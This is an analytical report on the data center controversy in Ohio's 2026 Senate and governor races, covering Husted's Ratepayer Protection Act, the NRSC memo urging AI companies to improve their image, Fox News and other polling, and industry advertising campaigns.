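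Brown did not answer when Sivaraman asked for his view of Acton's policy. Supporting it would have brought him closer to the 71 percent of Ohioans who wanted a temporary ban, but a halt would have put many construction workers out of a job. He could appeal to angry residents by attacking tax breaks and electricity costs, and still tell the unions that he did not oppose building data centers. Husted had even less reason to support a halt, since he continued to defend the industry.

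Some opponents of data centers found both men's positions inadequate. Austin Baurichter, a lawyer who volunteers for Conserve Ohio, wanted at least a 12-month moratorium and compared the candidates' promises to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. He estimated that about 65 percent of the network's members were conservatives or had voted for Trump in 2024, which helps explain why Brown thought the issue could win him votes outside his party.

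### Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act

Husted announced the Ratepayer Protection Act on 20 July, in Sen. Jon Husted's office's *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026). The bill was about "large-load" customers, which need 100 megawatts or more. State utility regulators would have had to consider two main standards for connecting these customers to the grid:

- The customer would pay the full extra cost of the upgrades it needed, through a special rate or a contract lasting many years. It would still owe the money if it cut back its operations or left.
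- The customer would give financial guarantees for the power plants, transmission lines and other equipment built to serve it.

Under the bill, state commissions would have had one year to begin considering the two standards and two years to finish, and they could then have rejected both. The bill itself would not have required data centers to pay anything.

The announcement of Husted's bill came the morning after Brown's ad about electricity costs appeared online, but Husted had formally introduced the bill on 16 July, nine days after Brown's first ad, according to *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026). Sivaraman's statement that Husted introduced it a day after Brown's ad therefore fits the announcement, not the formal introduction. A House subcommittee was already considering a version by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida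 Democrat, in June, before Brown's first ad, as E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* reported. Brown's ads may still have persuaded Husted to introduce his own version when he did.

Husted had been saying for months that companies should supply their own power. In February he told reporters at the Ohio Statehouse that data centers should recycle all their water and should make their own electricity so that ratepayers would not bear the cost. On 4 March he joined Trump at the White House, where technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to build, bring or buy the power for their new data centers. Husted's bill would have put parts of the pledge into federal law.

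Husted's campaign sometimes made these measures sound stronger than they were. In July his spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, told Signal Ohio that Trump had signed an executive order "requiring data center companies to fund their own power". The document was voluntary, and Husted's Senate office called it a pledge.

The bill would probably have changed little in Ohio. PUCO's special terms for AEP Ohio's territory already covered data centers as small as 25 megawatts, a quarter of the bill's threshold. The bill might have encouraged PUCO to extend similar terms to the rest of the state, but it would not have changed PJM's capacity price.

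Experts Sivaraman interviewed also expected little relief from Congress. Joshua Basseches, who studies energy policy at Case Western Reserve University, said the bill was narrow because the federal government had never legislated in this area. He predicted lawsuits and disputes between states and federal authorities if it passed, but he was encouraged that both parties agreed on the goal.

### How the bill failed in the Senate

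The House passed the Evans and Castor version 417 to 3 on 16 September. The next day Husted asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected because states would be free to ignore the standards, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

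Heinrich had written a bill that would have required large customers to finance the grid equipment they needed and let companies that paid for upgrades receive reliable transmission service in return. When he asked the Senate to pass his bill instead, Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other senator, objected, so each party had blocked the other's plan to make data centers pay.

Husted argued that by protecting ratepayers, the bill would also help companies keep building data centers. He told the Senate that if people believed every new data center would raise their utility bills, communities would reject projects, construction would slow and China would gain ground.

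On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take up the House bill, three votes short of the 60 needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026; CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, 2026). All 53 Republicans voted for the motion, along with four Democrats: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Senators then left Washington to campaign, and the bill stalled.

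Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their costs. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of trying to deny Republicans a victory before the election. Both had a point. The bill was voluntary, and Husted exaggerated when he told the Senate it would lower electricity prices. At best, it would have kept some future costs off people's bills. But nearly every House Democrat had voted for the same text two weeks earlier. The bill would also have made every state commission consider the question, which could have given consumer groups a chance to push for stronger rules.

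Senate Democrats also had a reason not to help Husted. Roll Call ranked him the most vulnerable senator, and passing the bill would have given him an accomplishment on the issue Brown was using against him.

### Husted turns against the tax exemption

On 22 July, two days after announcing his bill, Husted was still defending data centers on a conservative podcast. "If you're connected to a wire, you're using the data center," he said, adding that "we are the problem". Within about a week, he told the Statehouse News Bureau that Ohio should stop awarding the sales-tax exemption for new data centers.

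In the same interview, he blamed the companies for their unpopularity, saying "They've earned that backlash," according to WYSU. He thought they had done a terrible job of explaining the benefits, such as construction jobs and lower property taxes for residents, and had not offered to pay local communities' energy bills. He did not say that the state had made a mistake in attracting them.

Husted gave up little with the change. DeWine had already suspended new awards, Husted had no vote on the exemption, and the largest companies would keep their existing agreements.

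Husted denied that he had changed his mind about the industry. "It's not really a shift," he told Spectrum News, in an interview that MPR News quotes. He said he had always tried to hold the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes and hire local workers. He could reasonably claim that he had been consistent about electricity since at least February. But he had strongly supported the sales-tax exemption for years, and opposing it was plainly a new position. Property taxes were also a poor example, because local governments usually waived most of them.

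He also said the federal government should have little role in regulating data centers and state government a somewhat bigger one, but that local governments and residents should make the choice. This position was compatible with his bill, which left the final decision to the states. Natoce said some communities welcomed data centers for the tax revenue and jobs, while others had legitimate concerns, and that politicians should respect both.

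Brown said much the same about local control. Neither man explained what should happen when a council and its residents disagree, as they did in Ashville, or when a state board can approve a gas plant that the neighbors oppose. A general promise that data centers were a local decision would not have helped someone living beside the proposed plant in Millersport.

### The 2015 press release and Brown's reply

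Republicans countered mainly that Brown had welcomed Amazon's data centers in a 2015 press release. Fox News reported on the release on 8 August. Four days later the Republican Party promoted the story in *Sherrod Brown's Data Center Flip-Flop Exposes Stunning Hypocrisy* (Lovell, 2026), which accused him of cheering the industry's expansion as "great news". Husted had used the same words about Google's first Ohio data center in 2019.

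The press release shows that Brown once liked the kind of investment he now criticized. But the party exaggerated when it said he had come out in "opposition to data centers", because he had not called for a halt to construction. Mike Gonidakis, a Republican strategist, made a better argument on the WOSU panel. He pointed out that Brown was in the Senate throughout the years when Husted supposedly did the damage, and did not object until a few months before an election.

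Brown told WCPO that Husted could have set limits when he helped lead the state. Husted could not have set them alone, but he had six years to argue for them inside DeWine's administration. The requirements he favored in February 2026 were just as possible in 2023, when he was announcing new investments by Amazon and Google. He could have urged DeWine to ask for similar terms in return for new tax exemptions.

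Limits on new exemptions would not have affected most of the industry, because the largest companies already had their statewide agreements. The problem was also less obvious early in Husted's term, when the exemption still cost the state little. By 2024 the cost was large, yet he was still announcing new projects that December. Brown's criticism is fair for those last years, when Husted used his influence in the state government to promote more construction.

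## The memo of 18 August 2026

The NRSC's memo told AI companies that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else in his race against Brown. The NRSC based this warning on polls it did not publish. Public polls support part of its case, since majorities in both parties opposed having a data center near them. But Brown led by 8 points in a Fox News poll taken about five weeks before his first data center ad, and again by 8 points in August, after the ads had run for a month.

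### How the memo became public

The memo is a single page headed "Ohio Data Center Risk" and dated Tuesday, 18 August. News reports attribute it to the committee and do not name the official who wrote it. Axios reports that it went to "top AI companies", while ABC News says it went to AI companies operating in Ohio. Neither outlet lists the recipients. Many companies fit both descriptions, including OpenAI, which had confirmed its Pike County lease the day before the memo.

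Axios published the memo's main passages on Wednesday, 19 August. ABC News obtained a copy and reported on it that evening, and Signal Ohio obtained one independently the same week. The passages they quote match, so there is little doubt that the memo is genuine. None of the three outlets says who leaked it.

### The committee's argument

The committee began by telling the companies that Husted and Brown were in a "dead heat". Ohio had voted for Trump by 11 points less than two years earlier. To explain the tie, the committee wrote, in a passage that Downs quotes, "The new ingredient (and the new problem) is data centers." It said Brown had built his campaign around them, treating the industry as his "de facto opponent", and was doing so "because it works".

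A party can defend its candidate or attack the other one, but the NRSC said it could not repair "the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy". It said the companies would have to do that by explaining to Ohioans "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one", and that data centers would keep dominating the race until they did.

Finally, the committee appealed to the companies' own interests. It argued that even if a technology company did not care much which party held one Senate seat, it should care why Husted lost. If politicians elsewhere blamed data centers for his defeat, they would "not go near the next one". The committee predicted that the campaign against data centers would then spread far beyond Ohio.

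The committee also described a position it thought Republicans could win with. It wrote that Americans preferred, "by overwhelming margins", a Republican who would allow data centers only where residents approved them in a local vote and the companies paid for their own power and water. The memo contrasted this candidate with a Democrat who would stop all construction and so let China win the AI race.

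That comparison had little to do with the Ohio Senate race. Brown wanted local people to decide and companies to pay for their electricity, which is close to the position the committee gave its hypothetical Republican. He had not called for a halt. If the pollster's question included the line about China, as the committee's wording suggests, it would also have pushed people away from the Democrat. Someone could easily choose the Republican in that question and still prefer Brown to Husted.

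### What the committee did not show

Parts of the memo are easy to confirm, such as Ohio's high rank in data centers and Brown's heavy spending on ads about them. The committee's more important claims are about voters, and the published passages contain no figures to support them. ABC News reports that "dead heat" came from the committee's private polling, but it doesn't give the interview dates, the sample size or the questions.

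To prove that data centers were hurting Husted "more than any other thing in this race", the NRSC would have needed to compare them with his other problems. Even a complete poll showing a tie would not do that. The committee could have tested Brown's message about data centers against messages about prices, health care or Trump, or interviewed the same voters before and after they saw the ads. Campaigns often do such research, and the NRSC may have done it too, but nobody outside the committee can tell how large the effect was without the results.

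The claim that Brown used the issue "because it works" is also weaker than it sounds. Brown released three data center ads within about two weeks, so his campaign evidently thought they were effective. That judgment is some evidence, since the campaign presumably had its own polls, but campaigns sometimes spend a lot of money on messages that change few votes.

Downs writes that Cleveland.com called Husted "the face of data centers" in March, four months before Brown's first ad used the phrase, so Brown's campaign probably didn't invent it.

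### The Fox News polls of June and August

The committee's "dead heat" did not match the most recent public poll. Fox News interviewed 1,008 registered voters in Ohio from 6 to 10 August and found Brown ahead by 53 percent to 45, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown leads Jon Husted in Ohio Senate poll*. Fox had found the same result at the start of June. AARP (2026), which lobbies for older Americans, published a poll in late June that showed a closer race.

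| Poll | Date | Brown | Husted | Brown's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 28 May–1 June | 53% | 45% | 8 points |
| AARP | published 25 June | 48% | 45% | 3 points |
| Fox News | 6–10 August | 53% | 45% | 8 points |
| NRSC (private) | before 18 August | not given | not given | "dead heat" |

A Democratic firm and a Republican firm run the Fox polls together, so a bias toward Brown does not obviously explain the difference. In June the election analyst Charlie Cook wrote that good private polls for both parties showed results similar to Fox's, according to Political Wire's *Ohio Poll Could Portend Trouble for Republicans* (2026).

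Cook's remark is awkward for the committee. If the NRSC's own polls were among those he meant, Husted went from well behind in June to level by mid-August, gaining ground while Brown was attacking him over data centers. But the committee's polls may always have shown a closer race, or it may have described a small deficit as a tie. The committee has not released the earlier results, which would settle this.

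#### What voters said mattered most

Inflation was the leading concern in both Fox polls. In June, 43 percent of voters called it their top issue, compared with 12 percent for health care and 11 percent for immigration. *Fox News Poll* (Blanton, 2026) puts the share for inflation at 40 percent in August, and its summary of the results gives no figure for data centers.

This does not show that data centers were unimportant. The June questionnaire (Fox News, 2026) asked people to choose one issue from a list of eight that included neither data centers nor electricity. A voter angry about a data center's effect on their electric bill would probably have chosen "inflation and high prices", and voters who chose that issue favored Brown by 14 points. Brown's ads blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, so they could have worked by giving people already worried about prices a reason to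 blame Husted.

The June poll asked separately about a data center for AI "in your area". Sixty-five percent of Ohio voters opposed one, including 41 percent who were strongly opposed, and 32 percent were in favor. Majorities of Democrats (72 percent), independents (64 percent) and Republicans (59 percent) were against it, according to Fox News. Brown's ads had not started when the poll was taken, so he did not create this opposition.

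Many Republicans who opposed a local data center also supported Husted. He had the support of 86 percent of Republicans in the same poll, so at least 45 percent of Republicans, or about three quarters of those opposed to a data center nearby, must have both opposed one and supported him. Brown used his ads to try to make voters connect data centers with Husted.

#### What the unchanged lead can prove

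The June poll shows that Brown could lead by 8 points without any advertising about data centers. Voters' opinions of Trump and the candidates could explain the lead. Ohioans viewed Trump unfavorably by 57 percent to 42 percent and Husted unfavorably by 50 to 41, but viewed Brown favorably by 53 to 44. Forty-six percent were extremely or very concerned that Husted was too close to Trump, including a tenth of Husted's supporters.

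Sargent (2026) made the same argument about several states in *Fox Hits Trump with Crushing Polls*, a column in the left-leaning *New Republic*. He used Fox's August polls to argue that Trump was hurting Republican Senate candidates and that many Democratic candidates were doing better than their party's reputation would suggest. If he was right, Husted would have been in trouble even if Ohio had no data centers.

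However, the second Fox poll does not show that the ads failed. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points on a candidate's share of the vote. The margin on the lead is about twice as large, because a voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes. For a change in the lead between two polls of this size, the margin is about 8 or 9 points. The ads could therefore have moved the race several points in either direction without a visible change in these polls.

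The ads may also have kept Brown's lead from shrinking. In June, 13 percent of Republicans supported him, and 28 percent of voters with a preference said they might change their minds. Voters who leave their party's candidate in the spring often return as the election approaches, and Husted's side was campaigning too. If Brown's lead would otherwise have fallen to 4 points, the ads gained him 4 points even though his lead stayed the same.

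Data centers were already a political issue in Ohio by June. Fox began its interviews on 28 May, the day after Governor Mike DeWine suspended new sales-tax exemptions for the industry, and some voters may already have held the subject against Husted. The comparison is therefore a fairly weak test of the effect of Brown's ads, and it does not test the effect of data centers as a whole. It is most useful as evidence against the strongest version of the committee's story, in which a new issue turned a race that Husted had been winning into a tie, because Fox found no such change.

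### How unpopular data centers were

The evidence for the "toxic brand" is much better than the evidence for the "dead heat". In March, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building one locally, including 48 percent strongly opposed. In the Midwest, 76 percent were opposed. In the same survey, only 53 percent opposed having a nuclear power plant nearby. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never gone above 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

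Opposition was also growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reported that 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area in a June and July survey, up from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March. The March figure is far below Gallup's for the same month, so the level depends on how pollsters ask the question. The rise is more reliable because it comes from one organization's surveys. It was also nationwide, so Brown's ads in a single state can hardly have caused it.

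In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons. Half mentioned the resources they use, with 18 percent each naming water and energy. About a fifth were worried about traffic, land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher utility bills. Supporters mostly talked about the economy, and 55 percent of them mentioned jobs.

These answers suggest that the committee's request would have been hard to fulfill. The companies could easily have paid for ads about jobs, but jobs are why supporters already like data centers, and such ads would not have answered people worried about water or farmland. The question of "who pays" was harder for the companies to answer, because ratepayers across the region were paying part of the cost through higher capacity prices, which better publicity could not change.

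Better terms might have helped more. Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) found that likely voters nationwide favored a ban on data centers near them by 52 percent to 33, but favored allowing the centers when the pollster added conditions on electricity rates, property taxes and other benefits. People often respond better to an offer in a survey than to the same offer from a company they distrust. Still, the result supports the committee's view that opposition was not fixed, and suggests companies would have had to offer something as well as explain themselves.

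### Why the committee wrote it

The committee wanted the industry to spend money in Ohio. Signal Ohio read the memo as a call for technology companies to "start putting up cash", and a *New York Times* story, reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* as *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), called it a "desperate plea" for an advertising campaign. Ads that made Ohioans think better of data centers would have helped Husted even if they never mentioned him. The industry could afford them. Leading the Future, a political action committee with ties to AI companies, had raised $75 million for the year's federal elections, more than seven times what Brown raised in the first quarter.

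A fundraiser has good reason to describe a race as tied. Donors may give up on a candidate who is 8 points behind and may not bother to help one who is comfortably ahead. The committee also had to persuade companies that their problem was decisive, since they had little reason to pay for a campaign about inflation or health care. These incentives don't prove that the committee was wrong, but they would have encouraged it to leave out contrary evidence.

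The memo could also protect the committee if Husted lost. Eleven weeks before the vote, the NRSC wrote that party committees "cannot fix" the industry's reputation, which put the responsibility on the companies. Some other explanations would have been much harder to put in writing, because a Republican committee could not easily tell donors that Trump was dragging down its candidate, or admit without embarrassment that an appointed senator was a weak one.

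Still, there are good reasons to think the committee believed most of what it wrote. It told the companies that its own candidate was in serious trouble over an issue on which his record made him vulnerable. That was a damaging admission to put in a document that could leak, and the Democrats used it within a day. Others who were not asking AI companies for help had reached similar conclusions. On 12 August, *Poll* (2026), from the polling firm Cygnal, listed data centers among the forces shaping the midterm electorate, along with turnout, populism, distrust and economic frustration.

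Other politicians' behavior is stronger evidence than any memo. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium in August even though Trump strongly supported the industry. In Florida, Byron Donalds spent more than $2 million on a single ad in the Republican primary for governor, promising to protect the state from data centers that raise electricity rates. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had boasted less than a year earlier about a $40 billion investment by Google, called for an end to some of the industry's tax incentives. All three took positions that could offend a wealthy industry, presumably because they thought voters wanted them to.

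Democrats were also pulling back from data centers. In 2025, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had said he was proud of a $20 billion Amazon project. On 18 August 2026, the date of the memo, he signed an order with what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation" for data centers. The committee had warned that politicians might retreat if Husted lost in Ohio, but the retreat had already begun in several states. That makes the committee's account of the national mood more believable, but it weakens its argument to the companies, because saving Husted would not necessarily have stopped the retreat.

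The NRSC was probably right that data centers were a serious and growing problem for Husted. Its claim that they were his biggest problem is much less certain, and the committee had reasons to make that claim whether or not its polls supported it.

### The first reactions

Neither Husted's campaign nor the NRSC responded to WCPO, the Cincinnati television station. Husted's spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, did answer Downs, who writes for the conservative *Daily Signal*. She did not dispute the committee's description of the race. She pointed to Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act, which she wrongly described as "requiring" data center companies to pay for their power. She also said decisions about data centers should remain local, and accused Brown of ignoring the subject during three decades in Congress.

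DeWine continued to defend the industry and told WCPO that data centers were "valuable to economic development in the state". His answer did not help Husted, who was trying to show voters he would be tough on the companies.

Democrats used the memo to attack Husted. Patrick Eisenhauer, Brown's campaign manager, told Downs that Husted was "begging his special-interest buddies and corporate friends" to rescue him. Tony Wen, a spokesman for the Ohio Democratic Party, said voters would hold Husted accountable for their utility bills. WCPO reported that Democrats were already using the memo to raise money.

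Eisenhauer's reply pointed to a practical problem with the committee's plan. In his ads, Brown asked who Husted was really working for. If technology companies had responded to the memo by openly spending millions of dollars in Ohio, Brown could have cited the spending as evidence that Husted was working for them. The leak made this worse because voters could now learn that Husted's party had asked the companies for help.

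At a White House cryptocurrency event on the day Axios published the memo, Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center for the jobs and taxes, and that places that refused them would fall behind. He conceded that data centers could use "a little public relations help", which was roughly the committee's view of the problem.

None of the first reports on the memo quotes a reply from a company that received it. Axios described growing panic among AI chief executives and senior Republicans, and reported that the largest technology companies were hurrying to prepare media campaigns before public opinion hardened. The companies' internal polls were apparently as bad for them as the public ones. OpenAI had begun to make its case in Ohio before the memo. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised good jobs, business for local firms and investment in the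 community when he announced the Pike County project on 17 August.

Some people close to the industry blamed it for waiting so long. Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor, wrote on X in response to the memo that the situation was "a powder keg" and that the AI industry had "failed miserably in doing the basics" of selling itself. Ryan James Girdusky, a Republican strategist, also thought the companies had explained themselves badly. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, saw a problem that advertising would have a harder time fixing. She said people's views depended largely on how close they lived to a data center, and that the buildings had become a symbol of what people disliked about billionaires, large technology companies and AI.

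## The campaign after the memo, 19 August to 2 November 2026

Within two weeks of the NRSC's memo, a group funded by the AI industry promised to campaign for data centers in Ohio, but there is little evidence that many voters saw its campaign. Husted apparently never ran a television ad on the subject. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) used AdImpact's figures to report that, by 31 October, Democrats had spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio and Republicans had spent nothing.

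### The Senate race in the fall

In late August, AdImpact ranked Husted as the biggest target of negative data center ads in the country, with about $2 million spent against him. Democrats apparently spent most of their $28 million later, since MPR News put the total for all Senate races nationwide at about $5.3 million through August.

The $28 million is less than 6 percent of the $500 million or more that all sides spent on advertising in the Ohio Senate race, and some of it may have gone to other Ohio races. The Republican figure of zero is a little odd, because Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, had launched an ad about his opponent's position on data centers by late August, according to the Statehouse News Bureau. The ad may have run only online, or AdImpact's Ohio figures may cover only the Senate race.

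Brown spent another $437,238 on data center ads on YouTube and Meta's platforms. That was more than any other campaign in the country, according to a September analysis by the Absecon Group, a political strategy firm (Greenwood, 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*). In at least one of these ads, he again called Husted the "Face of Data Centers".

Husted answered mainly in the Senate, where he tried and failed to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act in September. Avoiding the subject on television may have been sensible, because an ad about data centers would have reminded viewers of an issue on which most disagreed with him. But it also left Brown's weakest claims unanswered. Husted could have rebutted the charge that he raised bills by "thousands of dollars" by showing an ordinary household's electricity bill.

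Trump still spent several minutes on data centers at a rally in Vandalia, near Dayton, on 3 October. He praised Husted for the bill, which Senate Democrats had blocked three days earlier. "You can't just turn them off. They'll go to China," he said of the data centers. The crowd had cheered his other policies but was much quieter when he discussed data centers, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump's Ohio rally gets quiet after he defends data centers* (2026). Husted had spent the summer trying to look tough on the companies, but Trump told supporters how much money the companies would bring to Ohio.

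That week Senator Tim Scott, the NRSC's chairman, told reporters that a gap of "just a few points" had closed and that the race was now "dead-even". In August the committee had told AI companies that the race was already a "dead heat". Scott's account suggests that Husted was behind when the committee wrote the memo, and that the committee described a small deficit as a tie. But Scott had good reason to sound hopeful a month before the vote, so his claim that Husted was catching up is not strong evidence either.

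### What outside groups spent in Ohio

Two of the largest outside campaigns against Husted were about subjects other than data centers. Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democrats, announced another $24 million of television advertising for the fall. It planned to focus on rising prices, tariffs, the war in Iran and Husted's vote to cut Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

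Three environmental groups, the League of Conservation Voters, NRDC Action Fund and EDF Action, spent $9 million on an ad campaign about a utility scandal, according to *Greens take on Husted in $9M Ohio Senate race ad campaign* (Cama, 2026). FirstEnergy, an Akron utility, had secretly funded the speaker of the Ohio House in return for a 2019 law that rescued two nuclear plants at ratepayers' expense. The ad said this happened "on Jon Husted's watch", when he was lieutenant governor, and that he would not stop new utility rate increases.

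Like Brown, the environmental groups wanted voters to blame Husted for their electricity bills, but they gave a different reason. Their ads and Senate Majority PAC's fall campaign together cost $33 million, more than Democrats spent on data center advertising in the whole state. Voters therefore heard several arguments against Husted at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one.

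On the Republican side, the Senate Leadership Fund had planned before the memo to spend $79 million in Ohio, nearly a quarter of the $342 million it intended to spend on eight Senate races, according to WVXU's *If money talks, the $79M infusion into Husted's campaign says a lot* (2026).

### What the AI industry did

Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the AI-funded committee Leading the Future, gave the clearest response to the NRSC's request on 31 August. It said it had about $50 million in cash and would start a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The money would pay for ads, local organizing, research and public education.

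Build American AI's backers include the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). The group's main message was that the United States should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment.

This was only part of what Husted needed. The group said it was focusing on issues rather than specific races for the time being, and it planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027. The $50 million was for a national effort that would continue after the election, and Axios gives no separate budget for Ohio. Nonprofits of this kind do not have to name their donors. They also generally do not have to report what they spend on ads that mention no candidate, so the public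 may never learn how much the group spent in Ohio.

By early September, Leading the Future's own affiliates had spent more than $28 million on House and Senate candidates who shared its views on AI regulation, but Moore reports no spending by them in the Ohio Senate race. The group's known role in Ohio was therefore the campaign it left to Build American AI and a new super PAC, Building the Future, which could support or oppose candidates.

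At the end of October, Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact whether it could identify any commercial that made an openly positive case for data centers, and the firm could not. That answer was incomplete, because in August AdImpact had described a positive ad from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas. Still, the firm would probably have remembered if a campaign had bought a lot of television time in Ohio to praise data centers.

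#### The industry's claims

Supporters of data centers answered the NRSC's questions about who benefits and who pays, but some of their answers did not fit Ohio well. The investor Gavin Baker published a case for data centers on X, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped spread it, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Baker pointed to work for electricians and plumbers, and said the government should require new data centers to recycle their cooling water. He also argued that property taxes could be worth more to the public than the sales tax a state gives up. In Quincy, Washington, data centers make up more than half of the local property-tax base. Ohio residents, however, would wait a long time for most of that money because of property-tax abatements.

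The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade association, had been running ads through local groups in several states since 2024. The ads in Virginia, Texas, Pennsylvania, Georgia and North Carolina had nearly 54 million views on YouTube by September. The ads include the claim that "across the nation, data centers are paying their own energy costs". Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Moore that the companies were not covering the cost of new power plants in most cases before regulators. The claim is wrong for Ohio, where data centers have raised the capacity price that every ratepayer pays.

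The companies could cite the Ratepayer Protection Pledge when people asked who pays, but it was voluntary and they had signed it months before the memo. Industry officials told Axios (*Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*) that they would win the argument locally, through training programs, community funds and promises to cover their costs. That approach suits a company seeking a council's approval, but it would do less for a senator who needed to change opinions across the state by November.

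Some Republicans thought their own party should have paid for the defense. One operative told Axios that Republican groups should stop trying to "shake down these tech companies" and spend what they had already raised from them, and named the NRSC as an example. The operative also said the companies' communications staff "don't know how to fight". Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, objected to the memo, saying senators had no business telling companies how to market their products.

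### Acton, Ramaswamy and the governor's race

The race for governor gave Ohioans a more direct say over data centers. The governor appoints the five members of PUCO (Henry, *Candidates highlight data center plans. Next Ohio governor will select regulators*, 2026). Mike DeWine, who could not run again, also wanted his successor to decide what to do about the sales-tax exemption, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026).

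#### Acton's "conditional moratorium"

Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate and a former director of Ohio's health department, announced her plan on 27 July. "If you do not meet these conditions, we do not want you in Ohio," she said. Signal Cleveland (2026) lists what she would require:

- The operator and its investors would pay for all the gas, water and electricity the project needs, and show that it would not raise electricity prices.
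- Union workers would build, maintain and operate the data center.
- Companies and local officials could no longer sign nondisclosure agreements.
- The project would have to meet standards for water use, air quality and quality of life.
- Developers would build on old industrial or commercial sites instead of farmland.

A company that met the conditions could still build under Acton's plan, although the word "moratorium" suggested a halt. In effect, the plan would reverse the state's default by forbidding a new data center until its developer qualified. The union labor requirement also helped ease the Democrats' problem with construction unions, because the projects that went ahead would have to employ union members.

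The condition on electricity prices could be very strict. A data center that takes power from the grid adds to demand in PJM's auctions, and its owner would struggle to prove that this did not affect prices. A data center with its own gas plant could meet the condition more easily, but its neighbors would then have the pollution that people in Millersport were fighting. It was also unclear how much of the plan Acton could carry out without the Republican legislature.

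She wanted more openness about tax breaks and the power to recover money from developers who broke their promises on jobs, but she did not clearly propose cutting or ending the sales-tax exemption. By the end of July, Husted was asking Ohio to stop awarding the exemption, while the Democrat running for governor was asking only for tighter terms.

#### Ramaswamy's offer of free electricity

Ramaswamy, a billionaire entrepreneur, had told the Jefferson County Republican Party in March 2025 that Ohio's data center boom was a "good thing." His main worry was that the grid would not keep up. He said a data center took two years to build while a permit for a new power plant took six, and he wanted to speed up the permits. In June 2026 he told a radio host that data centers should bring their own energy or pay for what they use, and that developers should look first at old industrial sites.

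On 6 August Ramaswamy went much further and set three requirements, according to *Ramaswamy, Acton take stances on data centers* (Skolnick, 2026). Families living near a data center would get free electricity, either as power or as money off their bills. The data center would pay its full property taxes. It would also meet strict air and water standards, with old industrial sites given priority. Ramaswamy promised to halt approvals of new projects by executive order on his first day in office, until the legislature had put the requirements into law.

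He wanted to end local property-tax abatements and send the revenue to homeowners as rebates, WYSU reported. "I'm not 'pro-data center.' I'm pro-Ohio," he said. The plan addressed property taxes, a concern he said he heard even more often than data centers, NPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reported.

The cost of free electricity would depend on how many families counted as living "near" a data center. At Columbus rates in July 2026, power for 1,000 households costs about $2.4 million a year. A company building a $500 million data center could afford that, although it is nearly ten times the annual amount Google promised the school district near Lima. If the offer covered 100,000 households, it would cost about $240 million a year, and few companies would agree to that.

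Free electricity would benefit people living beside a data center, who bear the noise and the loss of farmland, but it would do nothing for ratepayers in the rest of the state. Acton's plan focused more on those ratepayers' bills and included no payment specifically for neighbors.

Acton's spokeswoman called the pledge a "scam" meant to distract voters from Ramaswamy's record and his personal investments in data centers. Ramaswamy replied that he had argued for protecting ratepayers in early 2025, long before Acton did. His speech that March shows that he had thought about the strain on the grid, but at the time he wanted to build power plants and data centers faster, so he had plainly changed his position on the boom itself.

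Acton and Ramaswamy had a practical reason to go further than the Senate candidates, because a governor could keep at least part of a promise to delay new data centers.

### Republicans who changed course in other states

Several Republicans took a harder line on data centers in the days after the memo leaked. Mike Rogers called for a moratorium in Michigan. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) reports that Tom Barrett, a Michigan congressman, attacked "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to protect local control over data centers. It also reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas publicized an order that paused projects waiting to connect to the state's grid.

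The memo may have affected the timing, but all three men also faced Democrats who were already using the issue. Rogers's opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for state and federal moratoriums days before he won his primary in early August. Barrett's opponent, William Lawrence, told NPR that developers had proposed four data centers in the district since he entered the race. Lawrence had spent $345,000 on broadcast ads about them by late August, according to AdImpact. Abbott issued his order before the memo, after his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, began attacking him for recruiting the industry.

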